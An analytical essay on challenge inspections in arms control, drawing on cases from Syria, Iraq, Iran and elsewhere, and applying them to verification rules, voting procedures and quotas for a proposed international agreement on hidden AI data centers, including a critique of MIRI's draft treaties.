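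In May 2011, without further access, the agency judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof is impossible in such cases, so it has to draw reasonable inferences from everything it knows. On June 9 the Board voted to find Syria in violation and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that many members abstained and that some non-aligned states thought "very likely" was too weak for such a finding.

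Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three other locations in 2024, its last year in power. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that the samples contained processed uranium. After Assad fell that December, the new authorities promised unrestricted access, and in July 2026 they told the IAEA about another undeclared site. According to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026), inspectors confirmed about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal there, 55 of them in fuel rods.

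Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports the agency's findings that one of the three other locations was for making fuel and the other two stored construction materials. Syria had planned to use one of the stores for reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. In Arab News' *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the former government might have set off explosions at the reactor site to hinder an investigation.

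The Board unanimously closed the case on September 9, 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026). The origin of the nuclear material remained an open question, and Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, a British statement to the Board, asked for further reports on it.

The agency's inference in 2011 was therefore correct, and it was based on one visit, satellite images and the government's refusal to answer questions. But Syria did gain from refusing. In 2011 the agency could not draw any conclusions about the three other locations, and it did not find the 73 tons of uranium until Syria's new government reported the site. Similarly, remote evidence and a refusal may convince A that B has hidden a data center, but A may still not know how many others there are.

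### Why did the agency not demand a special inspection in Syria?

The IAEA asked Syria for voluntary access for years but never called for a special inspection, the procedure it had tried in North Korea. *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) urged the agency to make its requests legally binding and argued that if Syria then refused, the Board should find it in violation. VOA reported that Yukiya Amano, who headed the agency from late 2009, would not commit himself when an audience in the United States asked about a special inspection.

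The agency had little practice with special inspections. Heinonen, a former head of its inspections department, counted only two attempts, one of them in Romania in 1992. Romania's new government asked the agency in May to check secret plutonium experiments from the communist period. The agency reported the results in September, and hardly anyone noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported in 1992 that the agency had made about half a dozen special inspections in 20 years. The counts may differ because earlier special inspections concerned declared sites, where they were much less controversial.

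Heinonen traced part of the reluctance to use special inspections to the Board's decision in the early 1990s that they should take place "in rare occasions only". In his commentary for the Belfer Center, he wrote that some people had come to see them as a good option in theory that nobody ever needed to use. Disuse has led people to see challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in a similar way.

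North Korea's threat to leave the treaty was another reason for caution, and Syria would probably have refused as well. Even so, a formal request in 2009 might have helped, because a refusal would have given the Board a simple violation to rule on. Instead, the Board had to vote in 2011 on whether a finding of "very likely" was enough, which gave doubtful members a reason to abstain.

### When is a refusal evidence of guilt?

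North Korea and Syria both said the suspected sites were military. This explanation is convenient for a violator, but it can also be true, as when Iraq wanted to keep inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's guards.

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states would also refuse. In the earlier example, a flagged site had a 1.6% chance of being a violation. Suppose 60% of violators and 10% of innocent states would refuse a visit. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of a violation to about 9%. The refusal is suspicious, but 9% is well below the 20% needed to justify an accusation in that example.

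Now suppose the inspectors offer managed access that would protect almost any legitimate secret, and only 2% of innocent states would refuse it. If violators refuse as often as before, the ratio rises to 30 and the probability to about 32%. The requesting state can therefore strengthen its case by asking for less, because a refusal to let inspectors measure the power supply of one building is much harder to explain innocently than a refusal to let them roam through a military base.

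Syria's refusal was fairly strong evidence of guilt because the IAEA had offered to protect Syria's secrets and had asked for things as limited as construction documents. The agency also had independent evidence, such as the pipes and the uranium. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming guilt when a state refuses access, but doing so after every refusal would be risky. A better rule might be to infer a hidden facility only if the state has also rejected a reasonable offer of managed access.

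### Turquzabad: a clean-up that missed some particles

In 2018 Israel announced that it had stolen an archive about Iran's past nuclear weapons program. Satellite images show that Iran began removing shipping containers that summer from a site at Turquzabad, in Tehran. In a speech to the United Nations in September, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the site a "secret atomic warehouse" and urged the IAEA to visit. Reuters reported that Iran said it was a carpet-cleaning facility.

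In *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018* (2018), the Israeli Prime Minister's Office demanded that the IAEA send monitors with Geiger counters to the site, writing, "There is no reason to wait." Amano answered that the agency was independent and had to examine other people's information rigorously. Inspectors arrived on February 22, 2019, almost five months after Netanyahu's speech.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, called this a lost opportunity. Satellite images suggest that Iran used the time to spread earth and rubble where containers had stood, probably to make the site look derelict (Institute for Science and International Security, 2019). But the institute's images show that almost all the containers had gone by September 20, a week before Netanyahu spoke. Inspectors arriving the day after his speech would have found less disturbed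 evidence, but very few containers. The more damaging delay was the summer between Israel's announcement about the archive, which may have alerted Iran, and Israel's public request for a visit.

Despite all this work, the samples contained particles of processed uranium. Such tests can detect less than a millionth of a gram, as FDD (2019) explains, though each sample shows only what was in the spot it came from. Davenport, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, said in an interview that it would have been extremely difficult for Iran to remove every trace.

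The particles proved that uranium had been there, but did not show how much, in what form or where it had gone. Iran's explanations only partly satisfied the agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, Iran did not provide a technically credible account of the uranium at Turquzabad or at Varamin, another undeclared site. On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in violation of its agreement, partly for failing to explain such material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. As of September 2026, the inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, according to Murphy.

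Iran's large stock of enriched uranium worried other governments far more than the particles from one warehouse did, so the particles alone do not explain the war. But a visit that proves a violation without revealing its size can leave a dispute open for years. AI inspectors who arrived to find empty racks would face the same problem.

### What separated the visits that settled the matter?

| Case | What raised suspicion | Wait for access | What inspectors found | What followed |
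|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe, 1993 | Intelligence about a ship's cargo | About a month | Neither of the two chemicals | The United States conceded; China demanded an apology |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | Underground construction | About five months after talks in December 1998 | Empty, unfinished tunnels | A second visit agreed with the first |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Missing weapons and foreign intelligence | Almost none at each site, after four years without inspections | A few empty chemical munitions and some undeclared activity | War |
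| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium samples and satellite images | Access refused | Nothing | A finding of violation; nuclear tests from 2006 |
| Dair Alzour, 2007–2026 | Foreign intelligence, shared after the bombing | Nine months after the bombing, then no full access until Assad fell | Uranium particles in 2008; a reactor's cooling system in 2026 | A finding of violation in 2011; case closed in 2026 |
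| Turquzabad, 2018–2019 | Foreign intelligence and a public accusation | Almost five months after the speech | Uranium particles | Iran never fully explained them |

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because they are famous for having gone badly or embarrassed someone. Two of the six suspicions concerned particular places where inspectors found nothing forbidden, but that doesn't mean a third of all flags are false. The special inspection in Romania went smoothly and attracted almost no attention, and governments may have suspected many sites, checked them quietly and forgotten them. The cases can only show what may go wrong and suggest what helps.

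Faster inspections were not always more successful. The fastest, in Iraq, failed to settle the dispute, while the slow inspection at Kumchang-ri mostly succeeded. Speed is important when the evidence is easy to move and leaves no trace. The containers at Turquzabad and the equipment at Dair Alzour were gone before inspectors came, but uranium particles partly made up for that. AI chips leave no such particles, so speed would matter more under an AI agreement than it did in these cases.

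Buildings can also preserve evidence for or against the accused. The bare rock at Kumchang-ri pointed to North Korea's innocence, and the pipes at Dair Alzour undermined Syria's excuse. The power supply and cooling of a suspected data center could likewise support or weaken an accusation, even after a long delay.

Whether an accuser accepts an inspection that finds nothing depends partly on how specific its claim was. The United States could not easily keep claiming that the Yinhe carried two particular chemicals after its own observers had watched the search. In Iraq, it claimed that there were weapons somewhere in the country, which no number of clean visits could disprove. An AI agreement should require a state that requests an inspection to write down beforehand what it expects to find in the building and what result would change its mind. A government could still ignore the result, but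 other governments could see that it was doing so.

Consequences for refusal are the hardest part to arrange. Iraq opened its doors under threat of war. North Korea answered a legal demand by threatening to leave the treaty, and Syria waited three years for a finding that brought no sanctions. The deterrence example suggests how large the consequences need to be. There, a successful violation was worth 1 and detection cost 4. Suppose a violator expects inspectors to detect its facility with probability d if it lets them in, and to leave it alone if it refuses. It will let them in only if refusing costs more than

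$$d(1+4).$$

If d is 90%, the penalty for refusal has to exceed 4.5, which is more than the penalty for a proven violation, because a state that refuses also keeps its facility. If slow access has reduced d to 40%, a penalty of just over 2 is enough, but only because the violator expects to escape detection. Fast, thorough inspections therefore require a heavier penalty for refusal, which governments may be unwilling to impose on a powerful state. An innocent state that refused inspection to protect real secrets would face the same penalty, so the agreement would also have to offer it managed access.

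## Who should be able to order an inspection, and what stops requests from becoming harassment?

A heavy penalty for refusing inspectors gives a lot of power to whoever can send them. If B must open a building or face sanctions, A can hurt B by demanding entry to buildings A doesn't suspect.

A request is harassment if the requesting state would make it even if it knew the site was innocent. Suppose A asks to see B's newest data center. A may hope to learn how B cools its chips or what its military computes there. It may want to interrupt the work. If 100,000 chips had to stand idle for 84 hours, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection, and an hour of each chip's time was worth $2, the owner would lose almost $17 million. A may simply want B to spend money on escorts, lawyers and covers for its equipment. Or it may want newspapers to report, a week before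 a summit, that inspectors are searching B's data centers. (Random inspections also go mostly to innocent sites, but a lottery picks them, so A cannot aim them at B's most secret building.)

Fear of this kind of abuse has kept inspections out of treaties. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Soviet objections to on-site inspections were an obstacle during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national technical means instead.

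### Two inspection programs that ended in complaints

In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an illegal biological weapons program. That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open their biological sites to each other. Visitors could go to any non-military site, take samples and interview staff, as long as they respected commercial secrets.

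American and British teams visited Russian sites first and left suspicious of buildings and equipment that seemed to belong to the old program. Russian teams then made return visits and claimed that a plant in Vigo, Indiana, still had military potential. The US Army had built the plant during the Second World War to make biological weapons, but the drug company Pfizer had since used it to make antibiotics. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and by the mid-1990s the visits had stopped.

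The Russian visitors may have believed what they said about Vigo, or they may have wanted an accusation to set against the American and British ones. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and this is a problem for any rule against harassment. The case is also evidence against relying on reciprocity alone, because the right to make return visits was supposed to reassure Russia but also gave it an opportunity to retaliate.

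Inspections were more clearly abused in Iraq, where the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected weapons programs from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of Iraqi security services to find out how they moved documents and equipment before its visits. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for its own eavesdropping, partly without telling the United Nations. By then the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, including the security services and guard units that protected Saddam Hussein, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

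UNSCOM had a good reason to record Iraqi communications, but the people hiding the weapons also guarded the president, so the same recordings could help someone find and kill him. Similarly, a device that records traffic between AI chips might reveal the design of the model as well as a forbidden training run.

UNSCOM had also borrowed much of its staff from governments, which kept paying them. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly, so their careers no longer depended on their governments. A government could still recruit an inspector as a spy.

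### The drug industry's objection

Companies have worried about harassment as much as governments have. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. American drug companies objected that a visitor could carry away the secret of a product worth billions of dollars, perhaps by taking just a few cells of the microbe that makes it. They also feared for their reputations, since a visit from weapons inspectors looks bad even if they find nothing. The industry particularly opposed routine visits to companies that nobody suspected.

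Supporters of the protocol replied that drug plants already admitted government safety inspectors, and that chemical companies had adapted to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also left companies considerable control over what visitors saw. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put secrets at risk without catching violators.

The comparison with safety inspectors is weaker than it seems, because an arms inspector may come from a rival country, while a safety inspector works for a government that the company can sue and that wants the local industry to do well. The comparison with chemical companies is better because they had accepted foreign inspectors, but a chemical process is usually harder to take from a site than a microbe.

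A large AI model is too big for an inspector to send out of a building unnoticed over a slow connection, but an inspector could memorize the idea behind a new training method. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors might only look at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. This would reveal very little about the models, but it wouldn't work in an undeclared facility, which would have no monitoring equipment to check.

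### A vote to stop or a vote to approve?

The most common safeguard is to let other states judge the request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, instead requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote in favor, and gives them 96 hours to decide. Neither rule has been applied to a real request. The test-ban treaty is not yet in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

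An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a council has 15 members: four will support the requesting state whatever the evidence, four will support the accused, and seven are undecided. Each undecided member independently backs a justified request 60% of the time and a harassing one 25% of the time.

| Rule | Votes needed | Justified requests that go ahead | Harassing requests that go ahead |
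|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters can stop an inspection | 12 against | 100% | 100% |
| A majority must approve | 8 in favor | 71% | 7% |
| The test-ban treaty's share must approve | 9 in favor | 42% | 1% |
| Every member must approve | 15 in favor | 0% | 0% |

A vote to stop an inspection never succeeds here, because the requesting state's four friends are enough to defeat it. It would succeed only if a request were so baseless that even those friends abandoned it. Requiring a majority vote to approve an inspection blocks most harassment, but it also blocks 29% of justified inspections. Requiring one more vote raises that share to 58%.

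The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If half of all requests are harassment, the vote to stop is better than a majority vote only if losing a justified inspection does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as allowing a harassing one. Many governments would say the loss is that much worse when an AI facility could threaten other countries' survival. But the share of harassing requests also depends on the rule, because a state that knows nobody can stop its requests will probably make more harassing ones.

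The example also assumes that undecided members look at the evidence, but some may depend on the accused for trade or weapons. If they back a justified request only 30% of the time, 13% of such requests win a majority. A vote to approve therefore gives the most protection to the states with the most supporters, even if those states are no more likely to be innocent.

Under any voting rule, holding a vote delays the inspection. It also gives a council member that supports the accused a chance to warn it which site is suspected as soon as the request arrives. This is a good reason to let members vote before they learn the exact address, though they would then have less evidence to judge.

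### What may count as evidence?

An agreement can also restrict the grounds for a request. The test-ban treaty accepts data from its own monitoring network and from national technical means, as long as a state collected the data in line with generally recognized principles of international law. That wording is meant to exclude evidence from spies. The restriction makes a pretext harder to invent, because a state could make up a secret informant, but other governments can examine a seismic record or a satellite image themselves.

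The rule excluding informants' evidence suits nuclear tests, which shake the ground, much better than it suits hidden data centers. Insiders may give the first warning of a hidden data center, and one built under a mountain may show no heat or cooling equipment. Excluding informants would block the inspections that are hardest to justify with other evidence.

A compromise is to admit secret evidence but give it little weight. In the earlier example, a visit required signs with a combined likelihood ratio of 8.4, and steady heat had a ratio of 8. Suppose A also has an informant whose report it considers 20 times as likely if the site is guilty as if it is innocent. The council cannot question the informant, so it assigns the report a ratio of only 2. If the heat and the report are independent, the combined ratio is 16, and the visit goes ahead. The report alone would not have been enough.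 A could then harass B only at sites that already look suspicious to others, though that would still include most of B's large data centers.

### Quotas and the inspections that became routine

A quota limits harassment by volume. It does so without anyone having to judge the requesting state's motives, which is its main attraction.

Europe has the most experience with quotas. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons, required each member to accept a number of inspections that depended on how many military sites it had. Under the Vienna Document, a separate agreement on military openness, each participating state must accept up to three inspections a year, with no more than one from the same state. The inspecting state chooses the area to be inspected.

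These inspections became routine. American officers carried out the first under the Vienna Document's predecessor in August 1987, when they watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and governments later carried out thousands under the European agreements. Because states were expected to use their allowance, a request was no longer much of an accusation. A state that uses its allowance every year loses very little when the inspectors find nothing. Fear of a larger loss may have discouraged states from requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

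The European inspectors had an easier task, though, because they were mostly counting tanks and guns at bases the other side had already listed. Regular inspections also did not save the 1990 treaty once the politics changed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

With a quota, even a well-founded request has to wait until the next year once inspectors have used up a country's allowance. Under the Vienna Document, states have often rushed to use the few available inspections early in the year. An AI agreement could release its visits in stages, for instance five each quarter, so that a violator could never be sure of escaping inspection late in the year.

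The other weakness appears when all requesting states share one quota. If B may receive 20 visits a year, an ally of B could use up the quota in January by requesting 20 visits to empty warehouses. A limit on visits from any one state prevents this. It works less well in an agreement dominated by two rivals, A and B, because the limit would also restrict A, which needs most of the visits to B.

A quota also doesn't protect against a few well-aimed visits. A single visit might be enough for A to learn something valuable about B's best laboratory, so managed access has to address that risk.

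### Should an abusive accuser pay?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Executive Council finds that a state has abused its right to request an inspection, it must consider whether that state should pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty allows stronger penalties. If its council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can consider charging the state for the preparations, or suspending its right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

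Charges would hardly deter a large government, which would gladly pay a million dollars for a visit that reveals how a rival builds its data centers. They would mainly discourage poor countries, including those with good reasons for a request. Suspension is more serious, but in a treaty between the United States and China it would leave one of them unable to check on the other, and that government might well leave the treaty.

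Penalties can also deter honest requests, because harassment and an honest mistake both end with a clean finding. In the earlier example of an accuser who was 90% sure but faced slow access, exposing a violation had to be worth almost 1.8 times the harm of a clean finding to justify a request. Suppose that when inspectors find nothing after an honest request, the council wrongly calls it abusive one time in five, and the penalty does twice as much harm as the clean finding itself. The average harm from a clean finding then rises by 40%, and exposing a violation has to be worth about 2.5 times the original harm.

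A council should therefore penalize a state only on evidence of bad faith, such as forged images or an inspector caught with a hidden recorder. It would rarely have such evidence. Under this rule, it could penalize the eavesdropping in Iraq, but probably not the Russian claim about Vigo.

### Who chooses the inspectors?

If the requesting state's intelligence officers can join the inspection team, the inspected state has a legitimate reason to refuse the team entry. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bars nationals of both states from the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members reject individual inspectors in advance from a list, but a state cannot remove an accepted inspector once it has received notice of an inspection.

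If a state can object to inspectors after a request arrives, it can reject every name until it has cleared the building. Agreeing on a list in advance prevents this delay, but a state could still reject everyone who knows how to recognize a disguised server. An agreement could therefore require each state to accept a minimum number of inspectors with each necessary skill.

If an AI agreement between the United States and China barred both countries' citizens from inspection teams, the teams would lose a lot of expertise, since so many of the people who understand advanced AI chips live in those two countries. But technicians from third countries could count the chips while American and Chinese experts waited outside to answer questions.

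### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI, a research institute that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, helped produce two detailed draft agreements that differ on who can order an inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book that calls for a halt to developing such AI. MIRI's technical governance team followed it in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

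| | If Anyone Builds It | *An International Agreement* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a challenge inspection | A council with 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | A council that at first consists of the United States and China |
| Votes needed | A majority | Consensus |
| Can a council member block an inspection of itself alone? | No | Yes |
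| Deadline for access | 24 hours after the call for an inspection | The same |
| Limit on visits to each country | 20 a year, which a majority can change | 20 a year, which the council can change by consensus |
| Who approves the inspectors | The inspected and requesting states | The same |

Both drafts allow an inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", but neither defines "credible". The council can also act on the findings of the agreement's own analysts without a request from any state. The articles on inspections contain no penalty for abusive requests.

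#### Majority rule

The council in *If Anyone Builds It* resembles the UN Security Council without the veto. Neither the United States nor China could single-handedly block an inspection of itself or an ally, so the countries most likely to build a large hidden facility would be subject to inspection.

The limit of 20 visits protects states poorly against harassment, because the same eight hostile states that could order an inspection could also raise the limit. The limit is supposed to protect a state that has lost the vote, so the majority that orders visits shouldn't also control it. Requiring twelve votes to change the limit would be an easy fix.

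The number of votes needed is unclear. One article requires a majority "of the Executive Council", which would be eight votes. Another requires only "a majority" and allows the council to meet with two-thirds of its members present. If a majority of those present is enough, six states could order an inspection, and a great power accused by six small ones would dispute the result.

#### Consensus

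Under *An International Agreement*, China and the United States could each veto any inspection in its own territory or an ally's. The agreement exists mainly because the two countries distrust each other, but inspections would be most likely to go ahead in countries that neither wants to protect.

Under the draft, a single objection from the accused is enough to stop a challenge inspection. That is nearly the reverse of the voting rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose challenge inspections the draft presents as its model.

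Adding members to the council, which the draft allows, would make it even more likely to block justified inspections. If each member had an independent 10% chance of blocking a justified inspection for its own reasons, a two-member council would approve 81% of them and a five-member council only 59%.

MIRI has a serious argument for the change. According to *An International Agreement*, no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, so the structure aims to give each of them enough assurance with the smallest loss of autonomy. A majority rule is no use if the two countries refuse to sign. Each would also keep using its own intelligence agencies and receive everything the agreement's technical body learned.

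MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. Allies do not usually decide by majority vote whom to inspect. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the parties will not trust each other and must be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction.

The veto would be less harmful at declared sites, because inspectors from both countries would have to be physically present to approve any training run above a certain size, and monitoring of declared chips would be continuous. It would be most harmful at an undeclared facility, where there would be no inspectors and A could not send any without B's consent.

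A veto would at least leave a record. If A presented good evidence and B blocked the visit, A could draw the same conclusions as it would from a refusal. But the inspection article attaches no consequence to a veto, and B could always say it found the evidence weak.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may impose sanctions and, in an emergency or once other methods have failed, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks. The United States would therefore need China's permission to inspect a Chinese building but not to punish China over it. An agreement should make inspecting easier than punishing, or governments will punish on weaker evidence than an inspection could have given them.

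#### How long is 24 hours?

The 24-hour limit for granting access is much shorter than the delay the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. During those 24 hours, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may not search people or private cars.

But the clock starts only when the council calls for the inspection, and neither draft's inspection article sets a deadline for that decision. The most likely targets sit on the council, so they would hear about a request while the members were still discussing it. If the discussion took a week, B would have eight days to move its chips. The drafts also have a dispute procedure that gives the accused five days to explain itself, and a state that used it before requesting an inspection would give even more warning.

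Approving the inspectors could add to the delay. Both drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which should help, but they don't rule out objections after a request. They also don't specify who approves the team in place of the accusing state when the council acts on its own analysts' findings rather than a state's request.

The limit of 20 visits may be too low for the rest of the design, since both drafts require states to declare any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. That many chips use only around 16 kW, about as much as a small business, and a large country could have a huge number of places to put them. Twenty visits could provide a reasonable check on large data centers but almost none on sites near the 16-chip threshold.

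#### Has MIRI changed the rule?

MIRI doesn't seem to have revised the consensus rule. Its summary, posted in May 2026, still says the council acts by unanimous consent, including on challenge inspections. The conference version of the November paper, published in July 2026, leaves out the draft text and refers readers to the full paper. Posts on the MIRI technical governance team's blog, which run through September 2026, include no newer draft.

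MIRI has answered the related objection that countries would join the agreement and cheat in secret, in a post that covers hidden AI projects inside member countries. It does not seem to have published a reply to the narrower objection that an accused country could veto its own inspection.

### Triggers without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would avoid much of the voting. In their June 2026 proposal, a new international organization runs a Global AI Monitoring Network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Unusual patterns can trigger an inspection automatically. States can still request one, and the largest facilities also receive routine visits.

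The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% of mechanisms used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 4.9% in bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by treaty parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, whose findings would be harder to dismiss as political.

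The data fit that conclusion but cannot establish it, because they count what treaties provide for and do not measure whether institutional inspectors were better at catching violators or harder to abuse. Some of the counts must also be small. For example, 4.9% would be two mechanisms out of 41. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and the larger study of past challenge inspections is still under way.

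Rules that protect remote monitoring can help prevent both harassment and evasion. The database contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's satellites and other national technical means, and seven that forbid hiding things from them. All 17 are in bilateral treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be new. Both *If Anyone Builds It* and *An International Agreement* include it. If a state may not deliberately hide a site from another state's satellites, the other state can settle more of its doubts without requesting an inspection.

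#### Who sets the trigger?

Even with an automatic trigger, someone has to decide what counts as unusual, and that decision determines who gets inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it for later work. In the invented example with 2,000 sites, inspectors would visit about 100 places under the original flags, five times the limit in MIRI's drafts. The strict setting would reduce that to about 11 but flag only half of the violations.

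If a political council sets the trigger for inspections, its members will argue over whom to inspect when they choose the trigger. A government could propose a threshold that covers its rival's data centers but not its own. If the treaty itself sets the thresholds, no government can later adjust them in its favor, but they will soon be out of date. Technical staff could update them more easily, and both of MIRI's drafts offer a model. The head of the technical body can immediately change certain limits, including the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

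The power to change the limit would be dangerous if crossing the limit automatically triggered an inspection. Lowering it for a month could make a lawful site look suspicious. A safer rule would apply every change to all countries and delay it for a few months, so that nobody could adjust the trigger to target one building. The delay would also give violators time to adapt, but that is probably acceptable if the agreement keeps some random inspections.

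#### Who could manipulate it?

The accused state, B, would find it easiest to manipulate the warning signs that trigger an inspection, because much of the data would come from its own territory. B's electricity company could report a hidden AI facility as a steel mill. B could also set up decoys to use up the inspectors' available visits.

But a rival could also use the trigger for harassment, without having to put its name to the accusation as it would with an ordinary request. Export records come from the exporting country, so if A sells chips to B, it could add 10,000 imaginary chips to its records, and the network would show 10,000 chips missing in B. A could also use a front company to rent computing time in one of B's data centers and run something that looks like a forbidden training run.

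Using some of the data would also treat states unequally, even if nobody cheated. Export records reveal little about a country that makes its own chips. Voluntary measurements can cast suspicion only on the operators who send them, so a careful operator might send none. A facility that B has never declared would send no measurements and might sell no cloud computing, so power and chip records would be the main automatic signs of it.

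Despite these problems, automatic triggers would suit declared data centers, where inspectors could install tamper-resistant meters and check them regularly. For undeclared sites, a person should at least confirm the underlying records before inspectors set out, ideally with data from two sources that no single government controls. Joint tests on known sites could show how often the trigger is wrong.

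### A few visits by right

For two rivals, the European arrangement may be the most promising. Each side would get a few visits a year, which it could use anywhere in the other's territory without a vote, as long as its inspectors came from an agreed list and followed the managed-access rules. Neither side could veto the other's visits or wear the other down with requests.

A small allowance could be enough if the warning signs are good. In the earlier example, four visits to flagged sites with suspicious customs records would give a 25% chance of catching a given violation, slightly more than the 20% needed for deterrence. If violators learned to avoid the signs, the parties would need many more visits, made at random. It would then be better for an international body to choose the sites by lottery than for A to choose them on suspicion.

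For visits beyond the allowance, a council could apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused can't vote. Automatic triggers could help A decide where to use its visits. They wouldn't have to set off inspections directly until tests had shown that they worked.

A could still use all its visits on B's most secret laboratories, but it would then have none left for the buildings it suspected, and B could do the same in return. The two governments might not accept even four visits on those terms, since each would have to open military sites as well as commercial ones.
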